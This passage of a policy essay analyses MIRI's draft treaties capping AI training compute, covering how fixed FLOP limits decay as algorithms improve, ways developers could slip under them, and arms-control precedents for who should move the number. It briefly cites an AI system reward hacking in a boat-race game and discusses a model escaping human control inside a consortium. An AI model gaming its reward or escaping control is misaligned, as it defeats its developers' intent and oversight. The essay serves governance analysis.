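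MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give the assumptions behind the figure, which are 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. An H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, so:

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 730\ \text{days}$$

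The figure is correct on those assumptions. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles half as fast, the same run would take four years.

The drafts' limit on cluster size offers less protection than it seems to, because they measure a cluster by total processing performance, a US chip score that multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. A chip designed for 4-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations per second as an 8-bit chip with the same score. Sixteen H100-equivalents of such chips could reach $10^{24}$ operations in one year, if the developer could train well at that precision.

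The post-training ban is a bigger problem. The drafters compare their cluster limit with $10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in about a week, and with $10^{24}$ FLOP. But post-training becomes illegal at $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the same 16 chips would pass in 73 days. Someone could therefore download an open model and train it past the limit on hardware that nobody monitors.

A lower cluster limit would help in theory, and the drafters mention eight H100s as a possibility, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that even the limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The drafters chose it partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would own that many.

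### Carve-outs and forbidden research

Both drafts allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work considered safe by the Director-General, who heads the technical staff. A carve-out can permit a training run above $10^{24}$ under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller run. The drafters based the rule on a number to avoid arguments about purpose, but the carve-outs make purpose relevant again. A company could call a large general-purpose model a medical one, and officials would have to examine the data and the training method to check.

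A compute limit also does nothing to stop people from finding better ways to use the compute they are allowed. The drafts therefore restrict research as well. The paper covers four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the compute it needs;
- methods of training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits;
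- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Both drafts also cover kinds of AI other than machine learning. The book version restricts all research into them, while the paper restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The book version is also broader on training methods, covering any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, however small. The paper explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if it doesn't advance general abilities.

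A research division would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Export law generally releases technology from control once somebody publishes it, whereas these drafts would make publishing banned research a violation. Scher and colleagues compare the scheme to the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. They acknowledge that courts have never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

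The boundary would be hard to apply. If a graduate student found a way to train a model with 15 percent less compute, the book version would plainly restrict it, but under the paper the student would have to ask the research division whether 15 percent is a "dramatic" reduction. The paper's narrower wording protects more ordinary science but creates more uncertainty.

Enforcement would rely on watching people. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It treaty put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top conferences at about 70,000. Officials could interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters admit that a few people with common hardware could work unnoticed on a new approach to AI. Such an approach might need far less compute, and the training limits would then not catch it either.

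### Changing the numbers in a hurry

Both drafts let the Director-General change the compute limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the book version, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. In the paper, either the United States or China could block an extension.

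This is extremely fast by arms control standards. The 2018 proposal to list Novichok agents took 600 days to enter into force. The 30-day power reverses the usual order by putting the restriction before the politics. But a temporary limit is poorly suited to some of the emergencies it is meant for. If someone publishes a training method that makes $10^{23}$ FLOP as dangerous as $10^{24}$ used to be, the method will still be public when the 30 days end. A council member whose companies had benefited from the method could then restore the old limit by taking no action.

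### How quickly a fixed limit decays

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a run of $L_0$ operations after $t$ years matches an initial run of:

$$E(t) = L_0\, r^{t}$$

To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the limit to:

$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{r^{t}}$$

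With $r = 3$, a $10^{24}$ FLOP training run after three years matches a run of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start, which is above the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. To offset this growth, the limit would have to fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP after $\ln 100 / \ln 3 \approx 4.2$ years. The ban would then start at the level where monitoring starts now, and a training run on 16 H100s could exceed the limit in about a week.

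MIRI notes that newer data suggest a much faster trend but gives no figure. The table shows how faster rates would affect a limit of $10^{24}$. The rates of five and ten are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a $10^{24}$ run matches after three years | Years until the limit must be $10^{22}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.9 |
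| 10-fold | $10^{27}$ | 2.0 |

The best recent evidence of an acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any post-training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

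This doesn't justify a new value of $r$, because loss also falls when a company trains a bigger model or uses better data, and the curve doesn't separate these causes from better algorithms. The jump may also be a one-off. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Two indices of capability also don't show the jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

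Even if gw is right, sudden progress would be a problem for a treaty. A limit that regulators lower by two thirds every year keeps up with steady progress, but it fails if two years of progress arrive within a few months. Scher and colleagues share this worry, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Sudden gains also leave less time to notice that a limit has become unsafe.

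The drafters hope that the research restrictions would stop better algorithms from weakening the compute limit once an agreement was in force, but the restrictions would not apply before then. MIRI imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal. At the older rate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, that delay would weaken the limit by a factor of three to nine. The drafters had set the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP, below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms, but one year of progress at that rate would use up the margin.

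### What counts as an operation

Two honest engineers can count the same project differently, and the existing laws and drafts don't all follow the same rules.

The simplest dispute is over how number formats affect the count. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. The MIRI drafts take the total in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Using numbers shorter than 16 bits therefore doesn't lower the count, and using longer ones probably raises it, although neither draft explains how to calculate the equivalent. This dispute matters little for the training total compared with the cluster limit, because a given training run takes about the same number of operations in any format.

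Synthetic data make a larger difference. Developers often have one model write the text on which they train another. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights would use $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations to write a trillion tokens. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts this computation towards the cumulative total. The since-withdrawn American control on model weights left out data preparation. The MIRI drafts define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which writing text does not do. Read literally, they would let a developer use an old, very large model to write excellent training data without counting any of that computation.

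Reinforcement learning raises a similar question within the training run itself. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Most of the computing can go into the attempts. The MIRI drafts expressly include reinforcement learning, and California's law adds it to the original run, but a developer could still argue that failed attempts aren't training. An inspector should reject that argument, because without the failures there would be nothing to learn from, and the text ought to state in advance that failed attempts count.

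Splitting a project into several runs may be the easiest way around the MIRI limits. The EU's threshold applies to a model's cumulative compute, whereas the drafts ban "any training run" or "any post-training run" above a given size. Ten successive post-training runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ each would total almost $10^{24}$ without any of them exceeding the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but runs just under $10^{22}$ need no approval, so a developer could do many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds up the output of all the plants on one site for much the same reason, and a compute treaty could add up all the training behind one set of weights.

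No training limit covers the compute a model uses after release. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they use more compute to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities accelerated around the time developers scaled up both this kind of computing and reinforcement learning. The only one of its four measures that showed no acceleration tests models on a task that allows just five attempts and no outside tools. This suggests that some of the gains on the other measures depend on conditions that a training-compute total doesn't reflect.

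Scher and colleagues knew about this gap but left the running of existing models largely free because, as of August 2025, those models didn't clearly seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. By December 2026 the assumption looks weaker. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If existing models can invent new training methods, a treaty would have to require monitoring of the tasks people give them as well as the models developers train.

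### Limits on capability

These difficulties make a direct limit on capability attractive. A rule could forbid models that can automate AI research or help a novice build a biological weapon, and allow all others. It would not become outdated as algorithms improved, and it would not cover a huge but harmless weather model. The EU already uses capability as the test, and presumes that a model meets it when its training compute exceeds a threshold.

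The standard defense of compute limits is that a developer learns a model's abilities only by training it. MIRI argues that by then it may be too late, because nobody may be able to contain a dangerous model once it exists. A company could also cross a capability limit by accident, whereas it would be hard to perform $10^{24}$ operations without noticing. This is a considerable advantage for a criminal prohibition, because people need to know beforehand whether they would be breaking the law.

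The reply is strong but incomplete. A developer can test checkpoints during training and stop when an ability begins to appear, and the MIRI drafts themselves let officials do this. But MIRI points out that evaluators often fail to draw out everything a model can do and that test results may not carry over to the real world. Later post-training can also bring out abilities that a checkpoint didn't show. Tests are therefore better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and permission to continue training requires proof of safety. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, officials would also use tests of finished models to decide whether to change the compute limits for later ones.

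Pretraining loss might serve as a compromise between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a measure that developers could share when they set safety standards. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who considers this much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Better algorithms lower the loss, so their progress would not weaken a limit on loss as it weakens a limit on operations. A company can also forecast the loss of a large run from small experiments if it keeps its data and algorithms fixed.

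An international inspector would still need a common test. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders can't use to check a competitor's model. A shared test set would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the more serious objection. It welcomes the proposal but stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with the gap largely due to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. As Anthropic warns, it would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

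## Which features carry over to a line around frontier AI

The table compares a limit on training compute with the older lines. Exported computers have their own column because their limits, like those for AI, are based on arithmetic operations.

| | Uranium | Missiles | Chemicals | Exported computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Share of uranium-235, with a line at 20 percent | Range and payload, with lines at 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms | Which molecule or family it is, then the amount | Weighted operations per second | Total operations in training |
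| What ties it to the danger | Critical mass | A 1983 forecast of bomb weights, and the geography of Korea | Toxicity and past use, set against industry's needs | A loose connection with weapons design | A rough trend linking compute to ability |
| Margin between line and danger | About five weeks of enrichment in a plant the size the 2015 deal left Iran; experts dispute whether a bomb needs even that | Thin, since the forecast started at 450 kilograms | None for the ban; declarations start at 100 grams to 200 tonnes a year | Never specified | Unknown; proposed bans start anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ |
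| Who can change it | No single body; supplier states by consensus, and national regulators | 35 members by consensus | All 193 members, by two-thirds of those voting if anyone objects | 42 members by consensus; the United States for its own exports | The European Commission, subject to objection; state legislatures; a director and a council in the draft treaties |
| How long change has taken | Still 20 percent after seven decades, though American exports ignored it for years | Both numbers unchanged since 1987 | 22 years until the first additions, which took 600 days from proposal to effect | Ten new limits since 2000 | Too new to tell; the EU's original figure still stands |
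| What lies outside it | The form of the fuel and, in some rules, the quantity | Manned aircraft, and missiles that countries build for themselves | Nothing escapes the ban, but chlorine escapes routine declaration | Clusters of legal machines | Better algorithms, and compute used after training |

Several of these lines went wrong in a similar way, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, names after a fault in AI training. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A legal rule is similarly misspecified when the proxy it relies on fails to serve its purpose. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things its drafters did not want to restrict, or underinclusive, missing things they did.

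An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Some people drive safely above 55 miles an hour and others dangerously below it, but a speed limit is much easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely. A fixed compute limit, however, becomes a worse proxy over time, because a growing number of harmless projects exceed it as chips become cheaper, and a growing number of dangerous ones stay under it as algorithms improve. The article expects this to happen soon after any such rule takes effect.

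### Three conditions for a numeric line

If a ban depends on a number, the number's link to the danger has to be stable, inspectors have to be able to measure the number before any harm happens, and governments need time to react after somebody crosses the line.

The link between the measured quantity and the danger is most stable for uranium. The critical mass at 20 percent enrichment is the same as when Hafstad wrote his memorandum in 1954, so if the line is too high, it has always been too high by the same amount. Listed poisons are as deadly as ever, although chemists can invent others. Range and payload still describe what a missile can carry and how far, but the forecast behind the 500-kilogram threshold is more than forty years old, and large drones now fit the definition even though they don't much resemble what the founders feared.

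Training compute fails this condition because drafters are too unsure how fast a compute limit should fall to plan its decline. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) writes that a training limit works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and if models trained below the limit stay harmless. Better algorithms undermine both. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. A limit would need to fall a hundredfold in about four years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than fourteen months at the fastest.

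Compute is much easier to measure early. A developer can calculate the total before training begins, whereas uranium inspectors need a sample and missile analysts need design data. The purpose test for chemicals is the hardest to apply early, since it took more than nine years to establish who dropped the chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita. In a 2024 survey of 166 experts (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025), some liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others worried that companies could game them.

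Developers' estimates are of little use without a way to detect dishonest ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Baker, one of the more hopeful authors in the review, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Others point out that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect.

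Arms control limits differ most in how much time they give governments to react. The 2015 deal with Iran would have given them nearly a year, while uranium already enriched to 20 percent gives them weeks. An official can refuse to license a missile export, but nobody can recall the missile after delivery. A chemical arsenal requires a factory and tonnes of agent, whereas the Salisbury poisoning required only enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

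A compute limit by itself leaves almost no time to respond. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would pass $10^{24}$ operations in about seven hours. It would take more than nine months to reach $10^{27}$, but a limit that high might come too late. Limits on hardware can add time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four name figures, and two of those, by Miotti and by Aguirre, combine a ban on training above $10^{27}$ operations with a ban on computing faster than $10^{19}$ or $10^{20}$ operations per second. A run at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach the training limit, and a run at the higher cap would need 116 days. The deal with Iran limited centrifuges for much the same reason.

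Governments would also have to react before the run ends. A country can dilute its enriched uranium in front of inspectors, but Barnett points out that after deleting a model, a government may have no way to prove that nobody kept a copy.

Uranium can therefore meet all three conditions if the line is low enough and inspectors have access. Missiles and chemicals partly meet them. The measurement condition is the only one that training compute clearly meets.

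### Five hard examples

A treaty could reserve all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP for the consortium, or add a purpose rule that lets outsiders exceed that threshold for narrow permitted work such as medicine. It could instead define a generic family, such as all general-purpose models built by a described method, whatever their size. Or it could use a catch-all for any work that a developer knows, or has been told by officials, is likely to produce a dangerous ability.

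| Example | Number alone | Number with purpose rule | Generic family | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large protein model | Reserves it, even if it is harmless | Releases it, even if it is dangerous | Leaves it out, even if it is dangerous | Reserves it only if someone has recognised the danger |
| A run just under the limit with a better algorithm | Misses it | Misses it | Reserves it, along with far weaker models | Reserves it if the developer foresees the result |
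| Long post-training of an old large model | Misses it, or reserves every small change too, depending on how inspectors count | The same, except for permitted work | Reserves it, along with every small change | Reserves it if the developer foresees the result |
| A small model given vast compute in use | Misses it | Misses it | Reserves the training of all small models but not the heavy use | Could reserve the use, if the operator knows what it is for |
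| A published training method | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Could punish the author but not recall the paper |

Protein models are a common example of large but harmless AI, though it isn't obvious that they are harmless. Banning work on them would set medicine back considerably. Biohub, for instance, has released an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences that researchers can search for clues to poorly understood diseases. But a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than $10^{23}$ operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The order's general threshold was a thousand times higher. An exemption for medicine would therefore have to depend on what a model can do as well as its developer's purpose.

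A developer with a better algorithm has an incentive to stay just below the limit. If its method is three times as efficient, a run of $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations matches an older one of $2.7 \times 10^{24}$. The Soviet Union similarly worked around the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" by developing a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording only in 1979.

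A generic family would cover the efficient run, but it would also cover a student's chatbot a thousand times smaller. Definitions based on a method can also be too narrow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1992 American law that dealt with digital tape recorders in great detail but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law didn't cover them. A family defined around today's language models could fail to cover their successors in the same way.

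Whether long post-training is legal depends on whether inspectors count each run separately or add it to the original training. Suppose a developer trains an old model of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations for another $5 \times 10^{23}$. If each run counts separately, the new run is legal. If inspectors add it to the original training, the model is far over the limit, but so is any model of that size that a hospital briefly fine-tunes. A fixed allowance for all later training combined would work better than a percentage of the original compute. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but 1 percent of a $10^{27}$ model is $10^{25}$, ten times the limit for an entirely new model. The MIRI drafts' figure of $10^{23}$ could serve as the fixed allowance if it applied to the total and not to each run.

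None of the designs that depend on training covers heavy use of a small model. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only $10^{24}$ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Barnett replies that if dangerous results need a lot of computing, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This is reasonable for a single job, since 16 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed perform only about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a year. But separate attempts at a problem need hardly any communication with each other, so an operator could spread them over many small sites.

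Publishing a method involves no training run for inspectors to measure. A catch-all clause could make publication an offence, but it would probably also cover safety researchers, as the intrusion software controls did, and would raise the same free speech problems as licensing model weights. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that governments will need some research restrictions if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Drafters who find such restrictions unacceptable would have to lower the compute limit whenever a better method appeared.

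### A combination of rules

The examples favour a numerical limit for the reserved activity, supported by other rules. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the 1974 treaty that capped Soviet and American underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because a number is harder to dispute than a description. The AI limit should apply to all the training used to produce a set of weights, including failed attempts and synthetic data, with a fixed allowance for further training of older models. A company could then work out in advance whether it needed permission.

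The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. A consortium can respect this and still have a clear rule if developers who exceed the threshold must stop and ask for permission, which would depend largely on capability tests. Narrow models that passed could be exempt. A lower threshold would trigger declarations and tests, so that officials could see what smaller runs were producing.

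Unmonitored clusters would need limits on both speed and memory. Speed limits give governments time to react and make it harder to put vast compute behind a small model. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement already caps an unmonitored cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes. But its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting, so researchers could still look for ways to get much more out of a small model.

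A catch-all would fit better as a power to issue public, temporary notices than as a general duty on developers to guess which work is covered. An official who learned of a dangerous method could order everyone using it to stop while experts investigated. A developer below the threshold would be safe from prosecution until a notice was issued. The notice would have to describe the work in question, unlike the private letter that Anthropic received in June 2026.

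The treaty should also state what the number is for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses and regular reviews, though it notes that there is little evidence on whether the clauses work and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Here, a purpose clause would settle whether the limit moves with the best systems or stays fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition is sensible for choosing which companies to audit, but if it set the boundary of a monopoly, everyone else could build what the consortium had built a year earlier, however dangerous it was. A consortium set up for safety therefore needs a limit tied to a fixed level of ability.

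### Who should be able to move the number

A limit can drift without doing much harm, as long as somebody can correct it before the safety margin is gone. Suppose the drafters set it a factor of $m$ below the level they fear, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year. The margin then lasts:

$$T = \frac{\ln m}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, and less than seven months if it is sixtyfold. A procedure that took 600 days, as the one for the Novichok agents did, would finish a few months before the margin ran out at the slower rate, provided the change was proposed on the first day. At the faster rate, it would finish a year too late.

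This is a strong argument for letting experts change the number first and consult governments afterwards. But a state that has accepted a limit of $10^{24}$ has not agreed to one of $10^{21}$, which might close a university laboratory. Companies also order chips and build data centres years ahead, and a sudden cut in the limit could outlaw a training run that was legal when it started. Even regulators who promise speed can be slow. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said of chips redesigned around an export limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government took a year to control two such chips, the A800 and H800.

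One way to balance these concerns is to give different bodies different powers. A conference of all member states would write the purpose clause and set upper and lower bounds for the number. Only the conference could extend the reserved activity to a new kind of work, such as research or the running of existing models. It would decide by a two-thirds majority, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's members do, because a consensus rule would let any state with a profitable AI industry block a change.

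Within those bounds, a technical panel could lower the number at once, and the cut would stand unless two-thirds of the conference rejected it within, say, 90 days. In Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, an emergency change lapses unless it is approved. The closest existing procedure is the one the European Commission uses to change its compute threshold, but Parliament and the Council can object before that change takes effect. To raise the number, the panel would need a vote in favour, since nobody can reliably take back a model trained under a looser limit.

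The panel should not belong to the consortium. A low limit for everyone else keeps the consortium's competitors away, so the consortium has a reason to exaggerate the danger of their work. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and many saw conflicts of interest as a problem in setting them. Under Forethought's draft treaty, however, the project itself sets the limit for its potential rivals.

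A separate licensing office would rule on exemptions by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons. It could not change the general rule, and a tribunal would hear appeals. National governments would prosecute violations but could not reinterpret the text for their own companies, which the United States did with the missile guidelines.

The panel could make the limit more predictable by publishing a schedule, for instance a cut of two-thirds every year unless the evidence called for a different one. Runs already approved could finish unless tests showed a danger. The panel would also need a way to notice when the limit no longer corresponded to the same capabilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their instruments are losing accuracy. The panel could do this by training a model just below the limit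 every few months with the best known methods and testing its capabilities.

All of this would require states to give experts more power than any of the older regimes does, and they might well refuse. A larger safety margin would let governments keep a slower procedure, but it would also reserve more work that is harmless today.

### If the work is too dangerous for everyone else

A compute limit rests on the premise that nobody knows how to make AI above it safe, which can also be used as an argument against letting a consortium exceed it. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is surely safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own medical, industrial or military projects, and sooner or later one will. If the limit is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, a model above it could escape human control inside the consortium as easily as anywhere else. On this view,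 the only defensible rule is a ban without exceptions. People may also accept such a ban more readily than one that exempts the consortium, because they will resent being told that something is too dangerous only for them.

The older arms control limits support the warning about low limits. States have largely accepted strict rules on nerve agents, which have almost no civilian use, but limits on things people want to buy have come under constant pressure. Computer makers repeatedly got the limits on their products raised, and reactor designers now want uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. Exemptions and access to the consortium's models would relieve some of the pressure on an AI limit, but probably not all of it.

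The argument about high limits is less complete, because the danger of a run doesn't depend on size alone. It also depends on how carefully the developer tests, whether a rival is about to overtake the developer, and who can stop the run. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the work in a single secure facility. Forethought wants time to pause. It would also give the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut down the data centres, and would split the encrypted weights between them if this proves technically possible.

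Such measures could make a reckless run acceptable, but only if careful people can control the model at all. If they can't, reserving the work to the consortium doesn't help. Barnett's point about deletion also applies to the consortium, which could not easily prove to a suspicious government that it had destroyed a model it judged too dangerous.

An exemption is therefore reasonable only if the consortium has a limit of its own. It could train a model three times larger than the last, stop, and continue only if tests satisfied the outside panel and two-thirds of the member states. Going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ would take seven such steps. Forethought's plan, by contrast, would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to stay decisively ahead. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over it. The pressure to stay ahead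 would make it harder for a project to stop between steps.

The members would also have to agree in advance which test results would justify the next step. If they couldn't, they would do better to halt frontier training for everyone, as Scher and colleagues propose, and consider a monitored project later.

### Reserving a general-purpose technology

Another objection is that a consortium would be unfair. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons to all its members, but a consortium would let a few countries do work that it forbids to most. The reserved technology would also be useful for nearly everything, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

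*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws a sceptical conclusion from comparing AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and often ineffective, so armies lost little by giving them up. The paper describes the value of nuclear weapons as purely military, whereas AI offers military and economic advantages that reinforce each other. This overstates the contrast with nuclear technology, since enrichment plants also make reactor fuel, and commercial demand for that fuel is a large part of the problem with the 20 percent line. But correcting the overstatement strengthens the sceptical case, because AI has far more commercial uses than enriched uranium.

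Unequal bargains can last, however. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, though it lets five states keep weapons that the others promise not to acquire. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance, and warn that rivals will not see similar AI proposals as fair. The treaty also left peaceful nuclear technology open, whereas a consortium would reserve the most powerful AI to itself, even for peaceful uses.

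Hatz defends comparisons with nuclear history against critics who think the technologies are too different, arguing that a failed plan can show what to avoid and an ambitious one can make other ambitious ideas respectable. This is a fair defence of studying the Baruch Plan, but it gives little support to copying it. One alternative in the review, proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for others.

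Supporters of a consortium can reply that it would reserve the development of AI to itself but let others use it, much as countries could use Intelsat's satellites without building their own. *Taking control* promises that the world would get the benefits of safe AI and "democratic oversight" of its development. Forethought specifies that non-member countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

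Forethought reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing and divides half of that equally, so if 150 countries qualified, each would get only about 0.03 percent from that half. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, and only 23 percent is for sale to newcomers, so at most 22 of them could buy a seat. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding alone. That may be true, but a country without a seat would have to trust the founders to keep their promises once they controlled the most capable AI.

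A narrow definition of the reserved activity can weaken the objection. If the consortium reserved only general-purpose training above the threshold, and other countries could get timely licences for medical or climate models from an office they had helped set up, most of them would mainly lose the chance to build the most capable systems, which few could afford to build anyway. China can afford to, and under Forethought's plan it would give up that chance to a project in which the United States held 52 percent of the votes.
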